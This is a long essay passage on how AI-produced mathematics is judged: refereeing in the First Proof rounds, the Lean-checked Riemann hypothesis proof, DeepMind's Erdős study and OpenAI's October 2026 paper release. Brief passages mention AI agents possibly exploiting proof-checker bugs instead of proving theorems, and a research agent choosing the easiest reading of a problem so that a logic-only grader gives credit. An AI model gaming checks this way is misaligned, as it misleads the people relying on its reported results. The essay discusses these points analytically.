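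An average can also hide disagreement between referees. A full mark and a full penalty average to zero, the same score as no answer. GPT-6 Astra's answer to a problem about geodesic boundaries averaged 0.67, which could mean that two referees gave full marks and a third gave zero, or that all three had similar reservations.

This score matters because ProofCouncil failed the same problem. First Proof announced that each of the ten problems had been solved by at least one system, and Jiang and colleagues mention no other passing answer to this one. If the threshold had been 0.7 instead of 0.5, First Proof would probably have announced that the systems solved nine.

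### When developers do the grading

First Proof publishes its problems after each round, so developers can test their systems on them and grade the results themselves. Jiang and colleagues, who include members of the UCLA team, tried this with a new harness called Ansatz. They report that it passed all ten of the June problems. For nine, an AI model within the harness had accepted a proof of the full statement. For the tenth, the coin problem, Ansatz gave a partial answer.

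The score of ten isn't comparable with the five that referees gave UCLA's earlier system. Ansatz used a newer model, and its developers let it continue working on two problems after its time ran out. Ansatz also ran in September, three months after First Proof had published the solutions, although the developers blocked it from searching the web. More importantly, no outside expert graded the ten answers, and Jiang and colleagues say that their results differ from expert validation.

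Their own experiments show how much depends on who checks the work. In one version of the harness, the AI agents that proposed intermediate results also reviewed them, and they rejected only 3 of 831, so few that they were barely reviewing them. A separate AI reviewer then examined 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20. The sample wasn't random, so the true error rate could be higher or lower, and the separate reviewer could have made mistakes too.

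The harness accepted its own proofs for nine of the ten October problems, the same nine on which human referees passed ProofCouncil. This is mildly encouraging, because a reviewer that accepted everything would have accepted the tenth too. It doesn't show that the nine proofs are correct, since the tenth problem may have been hard for both systems.

### Conjectures and definitions

All three rounds tested only whether AI can answer questions that mathematicians have already formulated, which the organisers consider a limited part of research. In February, Abouzaid and colleagues gave the example of Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces. Perelman could find the proof only because William Thurston had developed a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a new kind of dynamics to describe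 how they change.

In June, the organisers wrote that finding interesting conjectures and the right definitions is at least as important as proving theorems. But they said they had no concrete proposals for experiments that would measure how well AI does this.

First Proof's method would be hard to adapt to conjectures. It relies on contributors who already have an answer and on referees who can identify errors in a different one. Referees of a conjecture would have to decide whether it was interesting. The test for minor revisions would not help them, because there is no standard way to fix a dull conjecture. Other mathematicians might show a conjecture's value by using it, but that could take many years.

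One of the June problems came close to testing this kind of judgment. It asked for a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain numbers, which means describing a collection of objects that the numbers count. Three systems found correct interpretations, each different from the others and from the contributors' own. The referees liked ProofCouncil's best of the three, and thought it simpler than the contributors' but more contrived. They found the other two slightly unnatural, UCLA's because it combined two objects with no real connection and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's because it needed an extra number. The editors gave all three answers the same grade, minor revisions.

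## The Riemann hypothesis proof and what a machine check settles

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had written with Anthropic's model Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper. He explained in the note that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument and did not want to post an enormous, unreadable document. The Lean community certified the proof as correct within a day, before anyone had written out the argument for human readers.

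The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a number *s* greater than 1, the function equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it in a standard way to every complex number except *s* = 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which implies that the number of primes up to any limit stays very close to a simple estimate.

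Mathematicians had turned to formal proof before when referees couldn't give a firm verdict. In 1998, Thomas Hales presented a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Fukui recounts that the referees were only "99% certain" of the proof and could not check all its computations. While their review was stalled, Hales started a project to formalise the proof, which he and his collaborators completed in 2014.

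### A day of checking

Anyone can run Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the joint statement that certified the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities report that dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same exported proof. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

Andrew Sutherland of MIT, the editor-in-chief of a number theory journal, was among those who checked the proof. He logged his results as they came in, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). All 175,187 files had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. By that evening, two independently written checkers had accepted the whole proof, one in 28 minutes and the other in just over three minutes. Older versions of two checkers declined it because they didn't support one construction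 it uses, and Sutherland recorded this as no verdict rather than a rejection.

Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, which uses the same family of models as the proof's co-author. That would be a problem if Claude had judged the proof, but the verdicts came from the checkers, and other people reproduced them.

Using several checkers helps because a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that the number of newly found bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers spiked in 2026, and that there was a worry that AI agents might exploit such bugs instead of proving theorems. Breitner had not seen an agent do so unless someone asked it to. All the checkers could still share a mistake if Lean's logic itself were flawed, much as judges can share a bias. To address this, Breitner wrote a checker called con-leche, with a formal proof, relative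 to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. It was the three-minute checker in Sutherland's log.

### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask about a Lean proof, particularly one written by AI. They appeared in a post on the blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The joint statement answers each of them for the Riemann hypothesis:

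1. Does the formal statement match the theorem as mathematicians understand it? The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people had compiled it without errors.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers put the hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the same statement.
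4. Is the proof valid? Several checkers had accepted it. They worked on an export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

A very large proof can be hard to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

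The third question matters because an author can give a theorem any name. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is very easy to write a complicated statement and call it "TheRiemannHypothesis" when it is something else. An author can also add the desired result as an axiom, or leave a placeholder where a proof should be. Lean can list every axiom a proof uses, and Alpöge's proof used only the three standard ones.

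Software can therefore do most of the checking for the last three questions. People have to answer the first, because it is about whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians meant.

### A value nobody chose

The zeta function has no value at *s* = 1, where the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But a function in Lean has to return a value for every input, which is also why 1/0 equals 0 there. Mathlib's definition of the zeta function therefore produced a number at *s* = 1 that nobody had deliberately chosen.

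An early formal version of the Riemann hypothesis depended on that number. According to Fukui, Buzzard and another mathematician, Ellenberg, noticed that if it had been zero, then *s* = 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. The mathematicians who formalised this part of the library, Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, showed that the value is about −0.98. The early version was therefore safe by luck. The current one excludes the point explicitly:

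if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ 1 and *s* is not −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(*s*) = 1/2

If the value had been zero, someone could have written a short disproof of "the Riemann hypothesis", and every checker would have accepted it. The opposite mistake, making the statement too weak, could be harder to notice. A version that covered only numbers with real part greater than 1, where the zeta function has no zeros, would be true and easy to prove.

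One way to test a definition is to derive known facts from it. Mathlib contains proofs that its zeta function equals −1/2 at zero and vanishes at the negative even numbers. Sutherland also connected Alpöge's result to arithmetic inequalities that mathematicians had shown to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. One of them, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, states that for every positive whole number *n*, the sum of its divisors is at most

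*H* + *e*ᴴ ln *H*, where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*

This version doesn't mention the zeta function at all, so a reader can understand what it claims without trusting Mathlib's definition of that function.

Few formal statements have had this much scrutiny. In November 2026 the startup Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the exceptional groups among them. In his Xena post he considers the proof's existence the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. His view is reasonable, since most mistakes in a catalogue would make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove, but this evidence is weaker than having someone read the definitions.

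Buzzard also looked at 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covers its main theorem.

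A formal statement resembles an ideal resolution criterion, because once people have agreed on it, the resolver has almost no discretion. But it can fail as the forecasting question about the South China Sea did, by settling a precise question that nobody meant to ask. Fukui therefore argues that a proof deserves more scrutiny if its author also chose the formal statement. Mathlib's contributors had stated the Riemann hypothesis long before Alpöge proved it.

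### Refereed but not accepted

The abc conjecture says, roughly, that when two whole numbers *a* and *b* with no common factor add up to *c*, *c* is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* and *c*. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted four papers claiming to prove it. The mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported in 2018 that the argument had a gap at one corollary, and that no small modification could repair it. Mochizuki replied that they had misread the argument.

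In 2021 the journal of Mochizuki's institute published the papers. He was the journal's chief editor, but a special committee that excluded him decided to publish them. The proof has passed peer review, but mathematicians generally still don't accept it.

The dispute over Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture is about correctness, supposedly the question that leaves referees the least discretion. Nobody has formalised his argument, so the dispute isn't a fair comparison between refereeing and machine checking. A successful formalisation would probably end it quickly, since the conjecture needs only simple definitions and few people could disagree about its formal statement. A failed attempt would settle much less, because Mochizuki could say that the people formalising his work had misunderstood it, as he already says of Scholze and Stix.

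Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, describes his own failed attempt to prove that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer of his paper declined to look for the error, because claimed proofs of this result almost always contain one that is hard to find, and advised him to formalise the argument in Lean. When he tried, he discovered that one step needed a claim he had never proved. He had shown that certain expressions were not perfect squares as polynomials, but he needed them never to take square values. The first does not imply the second, since *t*² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial but equals 1, which is a square, when *t* = 0.

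Lean confirmed that Fukui's theorem would follow if the missing claim were true. It did not show that the theorem was false. The reviewer's verdict was a prediction based on other people's failures. It was correct, but he learned what was missing only from the formalisation.

A checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, but people still choose which proofs to check. Dozens of people devoted computing time to Alpöge's proof on the first day. Fukui doubts that this case shows what would have happened if an unknown author had released the same files.

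### The Clay Institute's discretion

The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute created $1 million prizes. The institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) require a solution that answers the official problem description, publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and "general acceptance in the global mathematics community".

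The institute alone decides whether mathematicians have accepted a solution. It can consider articles, conferences, awards and anything else it thinks indicates consensus. If it then decides the solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the field. It doesn't have to explain its decision, normally keeps its deliberations secret for fifty years, and can change or reinterpret the rules.

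Publication is the most immediate obstacle for Alpöge. The rules normally require a refereed mathematics publication, and he has released only a note and code. If a journal published the proof on the last day of 2026, the institute could not award the prize before the end of 2028 without changing its rules. It can relax its requirements for where a solution is published if experts advise that the solution is likely to be correct, and the Lean certification would make that advice easy to give. It has not announced whether it will treat the original release as publication. The institute has shown some flexibility before. In 2010 it awarded Grigori Perelman a prize, which he declined, for a proof of the Poincaré conjecture that he never submitted to a journal.

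The other condition is acceptance. In *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the institute called Alpöge's announcement a moment of enormous historic significance, but expected an arduous journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". It acknowledged that its rules date from a time when formal verification was far less developed, but it stands by their principles of correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

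The rules require acceptance and don't mention understanding, and someone could argue that mathematicians already accept the proof because they trust the checkers. Fukui goes further, arguing that a slow test of acceptance made sense only when nobody could check correctness directly. The institute's reading is defensible for a prize intended to encourage deeper mathematics, but it makes the prize a poor indicator of whether someone has proved a theorem. A forecasting question about whether the Riemann hypothesis would be proved by the end of 2026 should resolve yes under Buzzard's criteria, but no if it required a Clay prize.

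People understand the proof better than they did, but still not fully. On 25 November a rewritten proof cut the code to 112,827 lines, about 1/150 of the original length. A 265-page guide for human readers reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but doesn't prove them. Other mathematicians have proposed a public collaboration to produce a readable proof.

The institute would also have to decide who deserves the money. Its rules allow it to divide a prize among several people, including the author of earlier work that the solution depends on. They don't provide for an AI, although Alpöge credits Claude with a decisive idea. If the institute can't decide who deserves credit, it may award nothing.

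### Research that a checker can't grade

A proof checker can settle a claim only if the claim can be stated in formal definitions and needs no evidence beyond the argument itself. Some mathematics is still awkward to state formally. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Clay problem, needed more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. This should get easier as Mathlib grows.

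Experimental research has a more lasting problem, because its evidence comes from observing the world. If a paper reports that a training method makes an AI model more honest, Lean can check the algebra but not what happened when the researchers ran the model. Another program could repeat the analysis on the same data, which Fukui considers the nearest equivalent to checking a proof. That still couldn't establish that the test measured honesty. Similarly, for theorems about AI safety, Lean can verify that a mathematical model of an AI system has a desirable property, but not that the real system behaves like the model.

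Research ideas are even harder to fit into this form, because a proposal to try something isn't a claim that can be proved. A conjecture can be stated precisely in formal terms, but proving it wouldn't show whether it was interesting, and First Proof's organisers don't know how to test that.

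## Erdős problems, OpenAI's October 2026 release and the question of importance

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems, scattered over many papers and books. Thomas Bloom started a website in 2023 to collect them, and by January 2026 it listed 1,179, of which 483 had known solutions. On Bloom's site, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find it, so an AI that solves an open problem hasn't necessarily done new mathematics.

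In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had found them in published papers. Weil deleted the post after a backlash, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes the achievement more modestly, as locating existing solutions. Finding them was still useful, because mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that others had already solved.

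Google DeepMind counted failures as well as successes in its study of the same website. In December 2025, its research agent Aletheia attempted all 700 problems then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that an AI checker inside Aletheia discarded most of the answers and mathematicians graded the rest.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
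| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's checker considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Answers that also seemed new in January 2026 | 5 |

Most of the initial graders weren't specialists in the relevant fields. They traded some accuracy for speed to narrow the answers to 27 for a small group of specialists to examine. The graders could not settle 12 of the 212 answers, in some cases because the question was too open-ended.

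### Right answers to the wrong question

Fifty of the 63 correct answers solved a problem that Erdős hadn't meant to pose. The usual cause was a technical term with two meanings. "Convolution", for example, is a way of combining two sequences *f* and *g* into a third, but mathematicians use two versions. For the sixth term, additive convolution multiplies entries whose positions add up to 6:

*f*(1)*g*(5) + *f*(2)*g*(4) + *f*(3)*g*(3) + *f*(4)*g*(2) + *f*(5)*g*(1)

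Dirichlet convolution multiplies entries whose positions have 6 as their product:

*f*(1)*g*(6) + *f*(2)*g*(3) + *f*(3)*g*(2) + *f*(6)*g*(1)

A question can be hard under one reading and trivial under another. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but nobody had given them to Aletheia. A companion paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), adds that Aletheia tends to choose whichever reading is easiest to answer. A grader who checked only the logic would give it credit for answering the easier question.

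Sometimes the mistake was in the problem. Aletheia found a correct and non-trivial solution to Erdős-75, a problem about colouring infinite graphs, as worded on Bloom's site, which had accurately copied it from a 1995 paper by Erdős. After consulting outside experts, Feng and colleagues concluded that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper, and they didn't count the solution. That was reasonable, but it gave the graders a lot of discretion, because they overruled clear wording in favour of what the late Erdős probably meant, a decision Lean can't help with. David Manheim's proposal for forecasting questions would let intent decide only when the wording is ambiguous.

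### Open because nobody looked

Aletheia had found five of the 13 meaningful answers already in print. It had worked out three more itself, but people later discovered older solutions to those problems. A 1981 paper answers Erdős-1089 in an offhand remark, apparently without its authors realising that Erdős had asked the question. Erdős-397 dates from 1980 and, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), was also a problem on China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

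The experts spent longer searching the literature and working out what Erdős had meant than checking the proofs. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five by January and to four by March, when Feng and colleagues reclassified Erdős-935 as a rediscovery. Such counts tend to fall over time because no search can prove that a solution is new, so a single forgotten paper can still refute the claim. Aletheia's reasoning logs showed no copying in the rediscoveries, but the underlying model could have absorbed an old solution in training, a risk Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

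DeepMind's experts also thought that none of the five solutions deserved its own research paper, and that the right specialist could easily have found any of them. The problems had stayed open because they were obscure. So a problem's age and the fame of the person who posed it are poor evidence that solving it matters.

### DeepMind's two scales

To make such judgments easier to report, Feng and colleagues propose rating each AI-assisted result on two scales. The first measures autonomy, with level H for mainly human work, C for collaborations in which both sides contribute something essential, and A for mathematics an AI produced essentially alone. They put a result in level H if talking to an AI led a mathematician to the key idea but the AI contributed no mathematics itself. They do this even if the research would never have happened without the AI, though someone else could reasonably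 choose C.

The second scale measures significance, regardless of who or what did the work.

| Level | Criterion | DeepMind's own results, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0: negligible novelty | Suitable for an Olympiad or a doctoral student's exercise | Three of the four new Erdős solutions |
| 1: minor novelty | New, but below the standard of a professional paper | Erdős-1051, on whether certain infinite sums are irrational |
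| 2: publication grade | Publishable in a journal in good standing | Five papers, one of them at autonomy level A |
| 3: major advance | Published in one of the top five general mathematics journals | None |
| 4: landmark breakthrough | Of generational importance | None |

Feng and colleagues insist that only mathematicians who are experts on a problem can assess the significance of work on it. The experts who rated this work included members of the team that produced it. They did not rate themselves generously, but the five Level 2 papers had only been submitted to journals, so rating them at that level partly meant predicting what referees would say.

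Level 2 is deliberately wide, covering the vast majority of papers that professional mathematicians write, so that nobody has to argue about which ones matter more. Judges will agree more often on a scale like that, but only because they don't have to compare the importance of those papers. Level 2 may also become less informative as AI output grows. The number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026) in *OpenAI, updated*, was sure by August that AI could generate a huge number of results that a reasonable, though not necessarily good, journal would publish if people had written them.

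### 372 problems in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal AI model on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted.

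About 42% of the manuscripts (300 of 719) came with a Lean certificate, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the papers, and Kevin Buzzard later found that some didn't.

By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three papers over a sign error and repaired 14 others. Together these 17 make up 2.4% of the papers, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at the frontier. But the figure can't be read as an error rate, because hardly anyone had had time to read the papers. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing, while the group theorist Henry Wilton expected checking and digesting the proofs he cared about to take months.

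Outsiders can't easily place most of these results on DeepMind's autonomy scale either, because OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs. Feng and colleagues suggest that anyone claiming an essential contribution from AI should publish at least the most important prompts and outputs.

### A top 500 chosen by AI

Leech and colleagues report that the release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics. AI models made that ranking, so it reflects their judgment of importance. If the ranking is right, OpenAI's model apparently solved nearly a fifth of the 500 most important open problems in a single release.

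One reason for doubt is that a language model learns what matters mostly from what people have written, so it may rate problems by fame rather than importance. Fame and importance can differ even within one conjecture. In 2026, an AI-assisted counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous statement about polynomial maps, for three or more dimensions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* points out that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open. A ranking with a single entry for the conjecture would give full credit for resolving the higher-dimensional cases, which interest specialists less.

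How OpenAI chose its 4,000 problems also matters. If it used AI models to find prominent ones, a large overlap with another AI-made list would be unsurprising. Wilton complained in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that OpenAI had not explained how it selected the problems.

Still, the ranking has some human support. In the same collection, Xiaolei Wu, who also works on group theory, says that part of OpenAI's list included almost all the major open problems in the field. Wu reached this judgment independently of the AI ranking, but it covers only group theory. Wu adds that some mathematicians in other fields were saying the solved problems in their own fields weren't so important.

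Those mathematicians may have been right, or they may have lowered their opinion of the problems after an AI solved them. Nobody can tell without a record of what they thought before. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, provides such a record for one small area. Bloom picked 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. Five AI models then attempted them with a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two problems. Critics know that Bloom made the selection, and other experts might not share his taste. But he made it before the test, so the results couldn't affect it.

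### Several verdicts on the same proof

In the most celebrated paper of the October release, OpenAI's model proved that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. By symmetry, none of the zeros the hypothesis concerns has a real part below 1/8, so the result excludes a quarter of the strip where they could have been. Previously, mathematicians could exclude only a thin region at the edge that narrows farther up the strip.

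The bound limits how irregular the primes can be. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the result implies that the standard estimate of this number is off by at most roughly 10²¹, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. The full Riemann hypothesis would reduce that to about 10¹². The paper proves the same bound of 7/8 for all Dirichlet L-functions, which are functions related to the zeta function that describe, for example, how many primes end in 7.

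Leech and colleagues rate this result separately on several questions:

- Significance: unprecedented if true, because many theorems that had assumed something similar no longer need the assumption.
- Originality: possibly "nothing much", a phrase they borrow from another commentator and follow with a question mark. The paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible.
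- Follow-up: yes, with a further paper already out and four others in the release citing the result.
- Practical use: none. Some algorithms no longer need random choices, but the random versions were already fast.

Mathematicians who gave a single verdict mostly talked about significance. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human author would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026). Tim Santens had considered such a result "complete science fiction". Calegari called it a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis. These views are compatible with the low rating for originality, since a proof can reach an extraordinary conclusion by combining known methods.

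DeepMind's scale works badly for the result. A result counts as a major advance if it is published in one of five journals, and Wilton says that OpenAI doesn't submit its results to journals. If the scale is read literally, an unsubmitted proof worthy of a Fields Medal would stay at Level 2.

Leech and colleagues also rate a paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. As evidence of the problem's significance, they cite the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thought it was arguably the biggest open problem of its kind. But the 62-page proof relies on two other papers from the same release that nobody had confirmed. If each of the three had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be 86%. The zeta result,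 which experts also described in superlatives, had a Lean proof with a nine-line statement, so the evidence that it was correct was much stronger.

Judges disagree about whether combining known ideas counts as creative. Roman Sauer recognised his own trick, and two papers that built on it, in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions deeply creative. When an earlier OpenAI proof turned out to combine ideas from two papers, Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* attributed it to superhuman patience in assembling puzzle pieces rather than a profound leap. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote one of those papers, described the key step as both creative and elementary. More checking would not settle the disagreement, because all three judges knew the ideas were old.

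### The August dispute over credit

That earlier proof was one of ten that OpenAI released on 1 August 2026, all with Lean certificates. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* originally stated that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Mathematicians objected to two of the ten:

- Sphere packing. OpenAI's model improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fill a space with a thousand or more dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said that the proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper by himself and a collaborator, which OpenAI's paper presented as its own. He accused the company of ignoring earlier work deliberately and said that this pointed to research misconduct.
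- Soficity. A group, in the algebraic sense, is sofic if simpler groups can approximate it in a certain way. The model found one that isn't. Its key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019, so Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge argued that people had been making progress. He thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity.

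OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. It planned small updates to the paper and corrected the sentence about a decade without progress.

The correction concedes Fournier-Facio's point. Miller's charge is more serious, and OpenAI's reply about correctness doesn't answer it. But the evidence in Scientific American's report better supports a charge of missing credit than one of deliberate misconduct. Establishing misconduct would require showing that someone at OpenAI knew about the earlier paper or didn't care to look.

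Failing to credit earlier work also distorts judgments of importance, because a solution looks like a larger advance if readers believe nobody had made progress for ten years. It also looks larger if they don't hear about failed attempts at other problems. In August, Persiflage passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten results.

OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study for the October release. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI describes protocols for revising papers and adding citations, and promises better citations in future releases. Wilton was not satisfied, partly because the papers named no authors. DeepMind's researchers had argued in January that humans should always write mathematics papers, because an author is responsible for the attributions as well as the mathematics.

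### Judging importance now or later

Most of the October verdicts were about the problems, because the people judging had barely seen the proofs. Proofs and Prompts had asked for gut feelings and published the first ones within two days. Wilton listed more than a dozen solved problems that he cared about a lot, including the Cannon conjecture and the Boone–Higman conjecture, but he had not looked at any of the solutions in detail.

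It is reasonable to judge a problem's importance before it is solved, as top mathematics journals do, because experts can often say in advance what a solution would be worth. Wilton explains that mathematicians give open problems their value by using them to measure progress and set long-term goals. If so, the mathematicians in a field are the right people to ask, and the best time to ask them is before anyone has a solution to promote or resent.

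The value of the ideas in a proof is harder to judge immediately. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but had no doubt that mathematicians could do new things with the ideas, some of them practical, if and when they understood all 372 papers. New work can follow quickly. OpenAI said on 1 August that its May disproof of an Erdős conjecture had already inspired further work, although OpenAI is not a neutral judge of its own influence.

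Later use of a result is also an imperfect measure of its importance. The four October papers that cite the zeta result came from the same release, so they don't show that other researchers found it useful. AI can also produce follow-up papers with little human effort, so their number is a weaker sign of importance than it was when each one took someone months.

A result can also stop being useful before anyone has time to build on it. Six weeks after OpenAI released the bound of 7/8, Levent Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis made that bound redundant for the zeta function. The bound for the other Dirichlet L-functions still matters, because the Riemann hypothesis doesn't cover them. In ten years, the part of the paper that made headlines may have few citations. That would not make Kontorovich's verdict wrong, since he was judging how hard the result was to reach and how much it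 added to what mathematicians knew in October.

Calegari expects mathematicians to assign credit differently as such results become common. Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, predicts that some of today's squabbles over recognition will seem peculiar, and tells students that understanding is the goal. OpenAI has moved somewhat in this direction. In late October it announced three more results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain problems take to solve. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, reports that the company handed the work to expert "shepherds" to complete. The shepherds should be able to judge the ideas better than anyone reacting on the first day, but people who have spent months finishing a paper also have a reason to think it important.

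## Expert ratings of AI research ideas

Someone who rates a research idea has to guess from the proposal alone how the research would turn out, whereas people who judged OpenAI's October release at least knew which problems an AI had solved.

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto ran the first large blind comparison of research ideas from AI and from experts. They recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Of these, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas, including 24 who did both. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence of what AI can do now. The findings about the reviewers are still more relevant than the scores.

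1. Each writer picked one of seven topics, such as coding or factual accuracy, and proposed a new way of prompting language models. They spent 5.5 hours on average and followed a fixed template. The AI received the same topic, template and instructions.
2. For each topic the AI generated 4,000 rough ideas, discarded duplicates and ranked the rest. The 49 top-ranked ideas formed one group. Chenglei Si picked another 49 from the same pool by hand, and 17 ideas were in both groups.
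3. An AI model rewrote every proposal in the same style. In a small test, experts then did no better than guessing at which ideas were human.
4. Two to four reviewers scored each idea from 1 to 10, without knowing where it came from. They spent about half an hour on each of the 298 reviews.

| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by AI | AI ideas, picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
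| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI's lead in novelty was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point, but the small differences in feasibility were not. Reviewers' overall scores were only weakly related to feasibility, with a correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.85 for excitement and 0.73 for novelty.

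The human ideas were probably not the experts' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their idea in about the top 43% of those they had worked on.

Rating ideas one at a time also hides repetition. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct, but a reviewer who reads a single proposal can't tell that the AI has made nearly the same suggestion many times. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) instead compares the whole range of ideas that AI models produce with the range found in papers by people.

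### How far the reviewers agreed

To measure consistency, Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of all ideas, then checked how often the other half agreed on which ideas were good and which were bad. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They report 66.0% agreement for the NeurIPS 2021 experiment and 71.9% for 1,200 papers about language models at ICLR 2024.

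Ideas are probably harder to judge than finished papers, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. The NeurIPS figure seems to describe whole committees. In 2021, a second committee confirmed 49% of acceptances and 85% of rejections, which average 67%. The ideas had only 2.3 reviewers each on average, so a "half" was usually one person. ICLR papers have more reviewers, and their public scores normally reflect some discussion.

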